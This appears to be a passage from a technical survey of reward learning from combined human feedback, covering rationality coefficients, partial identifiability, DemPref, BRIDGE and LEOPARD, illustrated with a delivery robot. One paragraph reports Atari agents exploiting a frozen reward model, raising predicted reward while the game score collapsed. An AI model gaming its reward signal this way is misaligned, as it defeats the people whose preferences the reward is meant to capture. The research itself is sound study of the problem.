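Combining feedback types partly resolves the ambiguity, because they all share one reward function. Suppose the owner compares X with Y ten times and picks X nine times, then gives ten demonstrations: six of X, three of Y and one of Z. Under reward A, the best-fitting β is 2.2 for comparisons and 0.83 for demonstrations. Doubling every value in A halves the coefficients to 1.1 and 0.42, but their ratio stays at about 2.6. That ratio determines which feedback type prevails when they conflict. Transport economists have used this idea since around 1990 to combine people's real choices with their survey answers.

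The overall level and sign of β remain unknown. Reward B, with coefficients of −2.2 and −0.83, fits the same 20 observations exactly as well as A. These coefficients would describe an owner who wants distance from people but tends to choose the worse option. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't reveal a reward function without assumptions about the person's rationality, and that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough. Designers usually settle the sign by assuming that people do better than chance.

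A shared scale also relies on both feedback types reflecting the same reward function. If the owner cares more about speed when steering than when comparing routes, the learner may wrongly attribute part of that difference to a difference in reliability.

Outside information can fix the level of β. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) includes payments of known value in the options that people compare. If the owner receives some money for accepting a slower route, the probability of accepting depends on

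β · (difference in payment + difference in value)

The effect of an extra euro on the owner's choices therefore gives β directly, and the learned reward is measured in euros. This assumes that an extra euro is always worth the same to the owner.

Absolute judgements can also help. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes each language-model answer by an average reward r and a standard deviation s for how much judgements of it vary. Comparisons alone can't separate the scale of r from the scale of s, so the method adds judgements of whether the answer exceeds each of two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The probability of a yes depends on (r − τ) / s, so the two thresholds give two equations that determine r and s. The thresholds have to be fixed in advance, because if the learner estimated them, they could scale along with the reward.

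### Estimating β without calibration

Without a calibration phase, the learner can treat β as another unknown:

P(r, β | D) ∝ P(D | r, β) · P(r) · P(β)

The better a single reward function explains a person's feedback, the higher the rationality coefficient β that the feedback supports. Summing over the possible values of β gives a belief about the reward that accounts for uncertainty about how rational the person is. The prior or the set of candidate reward functions has to set the scale of the reward.

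*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) estimated expertise and reward together from demonstrations, using a finite list of possible reward functions and expertise levels. It found that learners which assumed a known level of expertise were more likely to infer the wrong reward, especially from non-experts. The joint method did worse when the true values were missing from its list, and increasingly so as the listed values got further from the true ones.

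*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a shared reward function and a weight for each expert from comparisons alone. It proves that the data determine the weights and the reward up to a shift and one common rescaling, which can reverse every sign. The same algebra should apply to feedback types in place of experts, as long as the types provide evidence about some of the same reward differences.

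*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also varies β, in this case to counter cognitive biases in comparisons. *Robots That Know What to Ask* chooses its high and low β values by testing different values on simulated feedback. This avoids a calibration phase with real people, but the chosen values are only as realistic as the simulation.

Baur and colleagues come closest to the full problem, since their learner infers one reward function from four feedback types. It can learn the thresholds between rating grades from the data, but the researchers set β in advance, at 5 for comparisons and 5 or 10 for demonstrations, depending on the environment. They suggest that the learner could also infer these values under a plausible prior, but they did not test this.

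None of these systems estimates a separate β for demonstrations, comparisons and ratings from ordinary human feedback. Designers who combine these feedback types still have to calibrate the β values on known rewards or choose them themselves. If they choose the values, they can at least vary the ratio between them and see whether the conclusion changes. For the delivery robot, the conclusion reverses when β for comparisons exceeds twice β for demonstrations, so a designer who can't tell whether the owner's ratio is above or below two should not trust either conclusion.

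## What each feedback type leaves undetermined, and what combining removes

Even with the right β for each feedback type and unlimited feedback, a learner may be unable to identify a single reward function. Suppose the delivery robot's owner cares about speed and never makes a mistake, so they demonstrate route X every day. Reward A explains this as well as a reward function that gives X, Y and Z the values 2, 0 and 1, and more demonstrations will never distinguish between them.

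Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave an exact definition of this problem. They treat a feedback type as a function f from reward functions to data. f(R) is everything that unlimited feedback of that type would show if R were the true reward function. For noisy feedback, this means the probability of each possible answer. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable if

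f(R₁) = f(R₂)

The *reward ambiguity* of a feedback type is the set of reward functions that this type of feedback cannot distinguish from the true one. The definition assumes that people give feedback exactly as the learner's choice model predicts, so it does not account for errors in that model.

### Changes that feedback can miss

Some changes to a reward function leave the data the same. *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, and a *constant shift* adds the same number to each step's reward.

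*Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ is zero wherever the task ends. Suppose γ is 1 and a street corner has a potential of 5. The robot gains 5 points on reaching the corner and loses 5 on leaving it. Over a whole trip these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which is subtracted from every trip that starts there. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

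*Redistribution over next states* is possible when an action has uncertain results. Suppose the robot turns at an icy corner and slides left or right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either result has the same average as a reward of −9 for sliding left and 11 for sliding right.

The table shows which of these changes a learner can detect with unlimited feedback. It combines results from Skalse and colleagues with an analysis of constant shifts from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). A clip is a stretch of a trajectory. The Boltzmann rows assume that the learner knows β.

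| Feedback type | Positive scaling | Constant shift | Potential shaping | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | No | If trajectories can differ in length | No | No |
| Boltzmann demonstrations | Yes | If trajectories can differ in length | No | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | No | If clips differ in length | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of clips | Yes | If clips differ in length | Yes | Yes |

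Demonstrations don't reveal how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, because the demonstrator acts before knowing the outcome and so chooses based only on the average reward. Comparisons can reveal this, because someone comparing two clips sees the outcome in each, such as which way a robot slid.

Potential shaping is harder to detect when people compare only complete trajectories. If every starting state has the same potential, shaping changes all the returns by the same amount, so the comparisons stay the same. The delivery robot always starts from the same place, so comparing whole routes would not reveal any potential shaping.

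Boltzmann comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are in value. An owner who never errs always picks X over Y, whether the routes are worth 2 and 1 or 10 and 1. At β = 1, a Boltzmann owner would pick X 73% of the time in the first case and 99.99% in the second. Skalse and colleagues caution that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

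### A shift that reverses the goal

Suppose a robot earns −1 for every step and 3 for reaching its goal. A learner infers a reward function that gives 2 more points per step, so each step earns 1.

| Trajectory | True return | Return after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 5 steps | −2 | 8 |
| Wander for 5 steps | −5 | 5 |
| Wander for 10 steps | −10 | 10 |

The two five-step trajectories differ by 3 points under both reward functions. A person with β = 1 therefore has a 95% chance of choosing the one that reaches the goal under either function, so comparisons between trajectories of equal length can't reveal the shift. But a robot that maximises the shifted reward will wander for 10 steps instead of finishing in 5.

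Comparing the five-step success with the ten-step wander would expose the error, because the person would almost always prefer the success under the true reward but only 12% of the time under the shifted one. A demonstration would also help, since someone who wanted the shifted reward would not walk straight to the goal. Ratings expose the shift if the thresholds between grades are fixed or the trajectories differ in length. The off switch doesn't help, because standing still for the remaining steps takes as long as carrying on.

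Knox and colleagues saw this problem in grid worlds where episodes could end early. Learners that used the standard comparison formula did extremely badly without a special fix, with both simulated and human comparisons. The researchers suggest that this may be one reason other studies often force every episode to have the same length. Their rival formula, introduced earlier, avoids the problem. They proved that with unlimited comparisons it always learns a reward function with the right optimal policies, provided that people judge clips by how far each falls short of the best possible play.

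Reward models for language have a similar gap. People usually compare answers to the same prompt, so adding the same number to every score for one prompt doesn't change the predicted comparisons. It also doesn't change which answer to that prompt scores highest, but it can change which answers a developer keeps when selecting the best 30% across many prompts as training data.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this by training reward models on 5,239 prompts with four rated answers each. One version learned both the average rating for each prompt and the differences between its answers, while another learned only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the first version selected answers that people had rated 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, but it ranked answers to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). The absolute level of the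 ratings therefore supplied information that differences within a prompt could not.

A trained reward model can give useful values to a quantity that its training data leave undetermined. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models and subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score. This lowered the ratings of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The ratings fell even for the three models trained only on pairwise preferences, which do not determine the level of the scores on each prompt.

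### The intersection rule

When a learner has two feedback types, the true reward function has to fit the data from both. The reward functions that remain are the *intersection* of the set that fits the first type and the set that fits the second.

For example, if an owner who makes no errors demonstrates route X, the order of the routes could be XYZ or XZY. If the owner also prefers Y to Z, that comparison alone leaves XYZ, YXZ and YZX. Only XYZ fits both the demonstration and the comparison. But if the owner had already compared every pair of routes, the robot would have known the full order and the demonstration would have added nothing.

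In general, with unlimited data, adding demonstrations to comparisons doesn't reduce the ambiguity about the reward function if the comparisons already distinguish every pair of reward functions that the demonstrations distinguish. Skalse and colleagues prove that the two together leave strictly less ambiguity than either alone if each type distinguishes a pair that the other doesn't.

The table of invariances includes both complementary and redundant feedback types. Boltzmann demonstrations determine the scale of the reward but do not detect potential shaping, while noiseless comparisons of clips detect potential shaping but do not determine the scale. Boltzmann comparisons of clips of any length detect everything that Boltzmann demonstrations detect, so the demonstrations would be redundant with unlimited data and a correct choice model. Skalse and colleagues note that most feedback types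 have similar ambiguities within one environment, and suggest that collecting feedback in several environments could reduce them.

### Are comparisons enough?

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, published in July 2026, makes a stronger case for comparisons. It studies a teacher who knows the true reward function and chooses feedback that will convey it to a learner. The reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features such as contact with lava and distance to the goal. Each choice acts as a hard constraint, here on the weights w:

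w · (Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0

In this formula, Φ is a trajectory's discounted total of each feature, not a potential.

The paper proves in three propositions that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of weights than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or stops. It argues that each of the other types is a limited kind of comparison. A demonstration compares the best trajectory with alternatives from the same starting state, but does not rank those alternatives against each other. A correction also compares two trajectories from the same start. A stop compares a halted trajectory with its own continuation, so it constrains only the features that appear along that trajectory. Someone who can compare any two trajectories can supply all of these constraints and more.

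Almost by definition, comparisons do at least as well as the other types. To show that they do strictly better, the paper has to assume that at least one comparison has an answer the other feedback doesn't imply. For corrections, that assumption requires at least two starting states. The delivery robot has only one, so unlimited corrections between its routes would reveal as much as unlimited comparisons.

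The result can also fail when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. Gambling is better on average if the prize is 11, but worse if it is 9. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes are the same in both cases, since people prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. An error-free demonstration would distinguish the two cases, because the person would gamble only for the larger prize. The machine-teaching proof doesn't cover this example because it treats a demonstration as the trajectory with the highest return. The experiments don't cover it either, because they used environments without chance.

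Where comparisons alone would be enough with unlimited data, the case for combining has to rest on practical limits, such as the amount of data available. The machine-teaching paper measured the set of reward weights still consistent with the feedback in a small grid world after 1 to 20 pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest set throughout, because each one contrasts the best action in every visited state with all the alternatives. Comparisons nearly caught up after 15 to 20 pieces and should eventually overtake demonstrations, while corrections and stops levelled off at much larger sets.

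These budgets count a demonstration and a comparison as one unit each, although a demonstration usually takes a person longer, so a ranking by minutes of human effort could differ.

The choice of questions also limits what comparisons can reveal in practice. The theory allows comparisons between any two trajectories, but real systems often use short clips of equal length. Suppose a robot can take a one-step shortcut that loses 4 points or a road with two steps. If each step on the road loses 1 point, the road is better, but if each loses 3, the shortcut is better. A person who compares single steps without error will prefer a step on the road to the shortcut in both cases, so the robot can't tell which route is better. A demonstration of the whole trip would show it.

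Even when the learner can ask any question, many questions are uninformative. In one of the machine-teaching experiments, where agents had to avoid lava, randomly chosen stops led to lower regret than randomly chosen comparisons. This was because people stopped the agent just before it entered the lava, while random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched the lava.

Frequent mistakes in the feedback also slow down learning, and if the mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann rule, the learner can't rely on them to measure differences in reward. A second feedback type can then add information even if it would be redundant in theory.

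### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining reward functions give the same result for the intended use. Skalse and colleagues write this use as a second function g, which might take a reward function and return its best policy. The ambiguity does no harm if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also begins by describing the reward functions that predict the same comparisons, then determines which guarantees still hold.

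Most feedback types determine a best policy for the environment where the robot learned. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in all but the simplest environments, optimal demonstrations, unlike Boltzmann ones, determine only which policies are best, not how the others rank. This doesn't affect the delivery robot as long as X is open. If a market closes the square, the robot must choose between Y and Z, and its owner's demonstrations of X don't show which is better.

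A small change in the environment can cause larger errors. At the icy corner, the learner couldn't distinguish a reward of 1 for either result from a reward of −9 for sliding left and 11 for the other result. If new tyres make the robot slide left 90% of the time, the first reward function still gives an average of 1, but the second gives −7. Skalse and colleagues prove that when feedback can't detect reward being redistributed among an action's possible results, the average learned reward can take any value for actions whose results have different probabilities in the new environment.

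A change in the discount factor does similar damage through potential shaping. If the learner used γ₁ and the robot now plans with γ₂, the shaping terms no longer cancel. They leave an extra reward of

(γ₁ − γ₂) · Φ(s′)

for entering each state s′. Since the potential can be any number, a change from 0.99 to 0.98 can add 10 points to a state with a potential of 1,000.

These worst-case results show that the data can't guarantee good behaviour in the new environment, but a particular learner may still do well. Redistribution requires a reward that depends on the next state, so it can't occur if the designer assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Comparisons of clips also rule out redistribution, which is an advantage over demonstrations, but they don't determine the reward for anything that could not happen during training.

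The machine-teaching paper proves that, for linear rewards, even unlimited feedback in one environment can't reveal a feature's weight if every trajectory there has the same total of that feature. For example, a robot that has only worked in a flat town can't learn how much its owner dislikes steep streets. Across 200 random layouts of a six-cell grid, the set of weights still possible after seeing every optimal demonstration varied from a thin wedge to a large region.

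The paper's teaching method therefore starts by choosing a few environments that together expose all the available constraints, then chooses feedback within them. The researchers generated 50 environments in each of two domains and kept 10 from each domain for testing. The method brought regret in the test environments to zero in one domain and close to zero in the other, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback left more regret. It worked with each feedback type on its own, so most of the benefit came from choosing environments and questions well rather than from mixing feedback types. A real person doesn't know their reward function as a list of weights and can't choose feedback this precisely.

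### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Most methods pick one reward function that fits the data and treat it as the true one, but the function they pick is sometimes useless. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out that a reward function with the same value everywhere can fit any demonstrations, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Its method adds constraints, then picks the reward function under which the demonstrators outperform a known bad policy by the widest margin.

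Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action or answer whose worst possible loss is smallest:

x* = argmin over x of [ max over r in F of L(r, x) ]

F is the set of reward functions that fit all the feedback, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. Suppose the square is closed and the robot has narrowed the candidates to A and the reward function with values 2, 0 and 1. Choosing either Y or Z could lose 1 point. Picking between them at random loses 0.5 on average under both candidates, so it is the robust choice. The robot's owner can also use the size of the worst-case loss to decide whether to give more feedback.

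The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that fit the feedback, then reports the midpoint. The worst-case error is half the distance between those two values.

In a simulated example, a person named Alice assigns values to three kinds of object along a road. The Rob-ReL algorithm received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories. Given this feedback, the difference in value between two new policies could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't determine which policy Alice preferred. Rob-ReL estimated the difference as 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fit the feedback could have led to an error of 1.64.

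Planning for the worst case requires no prior over reward functions, but a single far-fetched candidate can determine the plan. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead proposes planning with the centroid, or average, of a bounded set of reward functions that fit the demonstrations when a robot has to act in a new environment. Averaging gives extreme candidates less influence, but it doesn't limit the loss if one of them is correct.

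## Demonstrations as a starting belief that comparisons refine

The delivery robot can learn how all three routes rank from a demonstration of route X followed by a comparison of Y and Z. Many systems likewise use demonstrations to narrow down the possibilities, then comparisons to choose among those that remain. They differ in what they use the demonstrations to initialize.

The robot can turn the demonstration into a *starting belief* about the reward. Later evidence shifts this belief by a known amount and can overrule it. With every β at 1, two answers that favour Z over Y cancel the demonstration's effect, and a third leaves the robot 73% sure of B.

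The robot can also use the demonstration to start its *policy*, by learning to copy the owner. It then drives along X with small variations, and the owner compares clips of those trips. The robot behaves sensibly from the beginning, but if it never tries route Z, the owner never sees Z, and the robot may never learn from the comparisons that Z is better.

### How DemPref builds and refines a belief

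DemPref, which Palan and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses demonstrations to form a starting belief about the reward, then refines that belief with comparisons. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, added a better way to choose the comparison questions and a rule for when to stop asking them.

DemPref assumes a linear reward, w · Φ, where Φ is the vector of a trajectory's features and w is the vector of their unknown weights. The designer lists the features in advance. For a robot arm reaching towards a goal, the features were the gripper's average distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle.

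DemPref first turns the demonstrations into a belief over the weights:

b₀(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(β_D · w · Σ Φ(demonstration))

Demonstrations have their own coefficient, β_D. In most of the experiments it was 0.02, while the coefficient for comparisons was 1, so one point of reward counted fifty times as much in a comparison as in a demonstration. The formula is quick to compute because it omits the Boltzmann rule's sum over alternative trajectories. As a result, a candidate reward function becomes more probable if it gives the demonstration a high return, even if it gives every other trajectory the same return.

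The robot then shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. It chooses the pair that maximizes information gain minus a penalty, which the designer sets for each question. The robot uses the answer to update its belief by Bayes' rule, then repeats the process until the penalty exceeds the information gain for every possible question.

Suppose the delivery robot uses β = 1 throughout and asks a question only when it expects to gain more than 0.1 bits. After a demonstration of X, asking the owner to choose between X and Z would gain 0.21 bits on average, so the robot asks. If the owner picks X, its belief in A rises to 98% and the next question would gain only 0.04 bits on average, so it stops. If the owner picks Z, its belief in A returns to 50% and the next question would gain 0.47 bits on average, so it asks again.

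Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that this is the best time to stop, but it compares stopping only with asking a fixed list of further questions. A robot that decides after each answer whether to continue can sometimes do better. At 98% belief and a penalty of 0.05 bits per question, the delivery robot stops under the rule. If it asked one more question, there is a 13% chance that the owner would pick Z, and a second question would then gain 0.21 bits. Asking one question, and a second only if the owner picks Z, gains 0.067 bits on average, which exceeds the average penalty of 0.057 bits.

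### DemPref in simulation and on a robot arm

To measure the value of a starting belief, Bıyık and colleagues simulated people with known reward weights in a driving game, a moon lander and a robot arm. They scored each learner by how closely the direction of its estimated weights matched that of the true weights. Without a demonstration, the learner needed 30 questions in the driving game, 35 in the moon lander and 20 with the arm to match its score after one demonstration and 10 questions.

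They then ran a study with 15 people and a real Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints. The arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. In simulation, these two amounts of feedback had given similarly accurate weights.

Participants judged that the arm trained with DemPref did the task better, and they preferred DemPref for future use. Both differences were statistically significant. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. With demonstrations alone, the learner often put too much weight on avoiding the block, so when the researchers moved the block closer to the arm, the arm sometimes didn't reach for the goal. But participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each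 question.

In the study, 15 comparisons helped more than four extra demonstrations. Nobody trained the arm with comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

This study used the 2019 version's selection rule, which selects questions whose answers the robot can't predict, so it can pick two trajectories that are almost the same. In a further study with the Fetch arm, 12 people answered 15 questions chosen by that rule and 15 chosen by information gain, and rated the information-gain questions significantly easier.

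### Why passive data should come first

Demonstrations are *passive* data in DemPref because the robot has no influence on what the person shows, while comparisons are *active* because the robot chooses the question. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a learner gains at least as much information by collecting the passive data first.

Suppose the owner never makes mistakes and the robot considers all six possible orders of the three routes. If the owner starts by demonstrating X, the robot can then ask about Y and Z, and the answer gives it the full order. If the robot asks first, it might ask the owner to compare X with Y. A later demonstration of X would make that answer redundant and leave the order of Y and Z unknown.

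The proof follows the same reasoning. Let D be the demonstrations, q* the answers to questions chosen after seeing D, and q′ the answers to questions chosen without it. With I for information about the weights,

I(w; D, q*) = I(w; D) + I(w; q* | D) ≥ I(w; D) + I(w; q′ | D) = I(w; D, q′)

The demonstrations contribute the same information in both cases. The inequality holds because a robot that has seen D can choose better questions, or at worst the same ones.

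The theorem assumes that the person gives the same demonstrations whether or not they have already answered questions. It also assumes that both choice models are right, that each answer depends only on the question and the reward, and that the robot asks the most informative questions. DemPref picks each question without planning ahead, which is enough to guarantee the result for one question but not for a series.

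In simulations of four tasks with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first consistently gave slightly better weights. Ignoring the demonstration gave much worse weights, especially after only a few questions.

The theorem is about the order in which to collect data, assuming the designer will collect all of it anyway. It doesn't show that demonstrations are worth collecting, since it ignores the time they take, and very noisy demonstrations can be less informative than comparisons.

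Noisy demonstrations also seem to make a poor start, though they do little harm if the learner knows how noisy they are. The danger is again an overestimated β. Suppose an owner who wants distance from people demonstrates X by mistake, and the robot assumes a β of 5 for demonstrations. It becomes almost certain of A, and its best question would gain only about 0.0001 bits. With almost any penalty per question, it would stop without asking anything. If it had started with comparisons, it would have gathered some evidence for B before the misleading demonstration.

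The theorem doesn't rule this out, because overestimating β violates its premise about the choice models. A consistent bias also violates that premise, as when drivers want a car to drive more cautiously than they do.

Bıyık and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their simulated arm task. Learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. They attribute this to the lower quality of the demonstrations in that task, which concentrated the belief further from the true weights. In the moon lander task, three demonstrations were better than one.

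### Starting a policy in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. An expert game tester supplied three to nine demonstrations per game. Each agent first learned to imitate the demonstrations, then practised with a reward model trained on comparisons between clips of its own play. The demonstrations stayed in the agent's memory, and throughout training it incurred a penalty whenever it did not assign the expert's action a clearly higher value than the alternatives.

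In some runs, the demonstrations also supplied comparisons. The researchers paired each clip in the first batch with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the expert's clip as better. This turned 500 comparisons into 1,500 without extra human work.

Most of the remaining comparisons came from a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. The table shows average scores with 6,800 of these comparisons. The last column includes the automatic comparisons.

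| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from more comparisons | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
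| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent rarely scores points by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent without demonstrations never did anything worth preferring, so it learned nothing from the comparisons. In Q*bert, demonstrations with about 1,100 comparisons led to better play than 6,800 comparisons alone. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

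In Enduro, the expert played poorly and the demonstrations held the agent back. Phasing out the imitation penalty during training improved its score, but the same change lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The automatic comparisons helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but, like the demonstrations in Enduro, hurt in Breakout, where the expert had missed the best strategy.

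Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward model from the best run of each game, so that it stopped learning, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents trained alongside a changing reward model. It found behaviour that the frozen model overrated, so its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed.

The frozen model had learned from comparisons of earlier agents' behaviour, which might not include the tricks a new agent discovers. When the model keeps learning, the annotator sees such a trick once the agent starts using it, and can mark it as worse. The researchers found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen.

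### Searching only near the demonstrations

Demonstrations can also set a hard limit on the policies that the learner considers. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) proposed an algorithm called BRIDGE, which learns a policy by imitation and then considers only policies with a similar distribution of trajectories. The person compares only trajectories from these policies, which keeps the robot away from wild and possibly dangerous behaviour.

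With n demonstrations, the radius of the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Macuglia and colleagues prove that the total regret over T rounds of comparisons is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · γ)

Here γ is the lowest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any state-action pair. For a fixed T, the bound falls to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

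The proof assumes that the demonstrations come from the best policy. With enough of them, imitation alone would find that policy, so the theorem covers only how quickly a learner can learn from a good expert. It does not cover correcting a bad expert's mistakes.

The experiments tested imperfect demonstrations in a small grid world by replacing some of the expert's actions with random ones. This made the demonstrations much less effective at narrowing the search. After 1,000 demonstrations, 8% of the candidate policies remained inside the boundary when no actions were random, 66% when one in ten was random, and 95% when one in five was random.

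A boundary that is too tight does more damage. When Macuglia and colleagues reduced the radius too far in a simulated arm task, the boundary excluded the best policies and regret rose. No comparison could restore those policies, whereas enough contrary answers can reverse a starting belief that gives every candidate some probability.

BRIDGE had lower total regret than imitation or comparisons alone in all four simulated environments. In the two continuous control tasks, however, the compar 

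ison-only baseline also benefited from the demonstrations, because both it and BRIDGE searched a set of policies made by adding random noise to the imitated one.

### What staging can lose

DemPref loses no evidence by learning in stages, because the starting belief remains a factor in every later posterior. A neural network trained on demonstrations and then only on comparisons may lose what it learned from the demonstrations, because nothing in the second stage preserves it. For example, a network that learned a high value for route X could change that value while training on comparisons between routes Y and Z.

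Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, warn that a learner may forget information found only in the demonstrations, or never use it if the agent explores too little. Their method, LEOPARD, trains one reward model on both feedback types throughout. They compared it with a staged method that learned a reward from demonstrations and then fine-tuned it on comparisons. All the feedback was simulated. Each score below is the final reward averaged over up to 16 runs. For the staged method and its demonstration stage, the table shows the best of four training settings.

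| Environment | LEOPARD, both types | Staged, both types | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | Demonstration stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 5,020 | 1,790 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | 580 | 849 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −34 | −159 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 3,000 | 1,780 |

In three of the four environments, the staged method did far worse than its demonstration stage alone. Forgetting could explain this, but the demonstration-only runs also had twice as many demonstrations. The gap between LEOPARD and the staged method doesn't isolate the benefit of joint training either, because LEOPARD also used rankings of the demonstrations and a different training procedure. Even without comparisons, LEOPARD beat the staged method in every environment.

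Joint training can also go wrong. Brown and colleagues tested an older method that trains on an imitation objective and comparisons at the same time. It did better than the staged method in Lunar Lander and Ant but worse in the other two environments. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute that method's instability to interference between its two objectives.

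Their own method keeps a single objective and uses demonstrations to interpret the comparisons. Preferring one clip to another doesn't show which moments made it better, so the method gives more weight to the steps that most resemble a demonstrated step. With one demonstration and 200 comparisons, a simulated robot arm succeeded at a sweeping task 75% of the time, against 23% with a standard reward model trained on comparisons alone.

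Forgetting also affects language models when demonstrations come last. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) analyses models trained on comparisons and then on written examples. Some parameter settings suit both objectives, but sequential training misses them because each stage optimises only one. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies successive stages of comparison training with different objectives. It examines whether later stages weaken earlier preferences evenly or only for certain pairs of answers, and whether direct conflict between the objectives explains the weakening.

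## Converting every feedback type into comparisons

Training one reward model on all the feedback at once avoids the forgetting that can affect staged methods, but it needs a loss that suits every feedback type. The simplest solution is to rewrite each piece of feedback as one or more pairs, each with a better trajectory and a worse one. The model then trains on these pairs as if a person had compared the two trajectories in each.

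### How the rewriting works

The table shows the pairs for the delivery robot. F is a failed attempt in which the owner steers the robot into a fountain to show what to avoid.

| Feedback | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Demonstration of X | X over Y, X over Z |
| Correction from X to Z | Z over X |
| Ranking of X, then Y, then Z | X over Y, X over Z, Y over Z |
| Failed attempt F | Each of the robot's own trips over F |
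| Ratings of 8 for Y and 5 for X | Y over X |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability with β = 1, summed over all the pairs:

loss = −Σ log P(better preferred to worse)

A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the reward model scores both trajectories equally. It adds 0.13 if the better trajectory scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

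There is often more than one way to form the pairs. Wang and Fitzgerald first turned each correction into a single pair, ranking the corrected path above the path the robot had planned. They then divided both paths into 30 matching points and compared them point by point. The single pair gave an error of 0.70 and the 30 pairs gave 0.07, on a measure that is zero when the learner infers the person's goal perfectly.

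They also formed pairs from the robot's behaviour before the correction, assuming it got steadily worse until the person stepped in. A stretch of 100 moments gives 99 pairs of neighbouring moments, or 4,950 pairs if every moment is paired with every later one. Using neighbouring pairs gave an average error of 0.94 seconds in predicting the time left until a correction, compared with 1.14 seconds using a random sample of all the pairs. This is probably because a correction is good evidence that the robot's behaviour had just got worse, but weak evidence about how moments long before it rank against each other.

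### Choosing the worse trajectory

A demonstration supplies only the better half of each pair, so the designer has to choose the worse half, and that choice determines what the robot can learn. Suppose the owner demonstrates X and the designer pairs it with a trip in which the robot drives in circles, worth −5 under both reward functions. The probability of preferring X is 99.9% under A and 99.3% under B, so the pair would barely change the robot's belief about which is right. Pairing X with Z instead would raise its belief in A from 50% to 88%.

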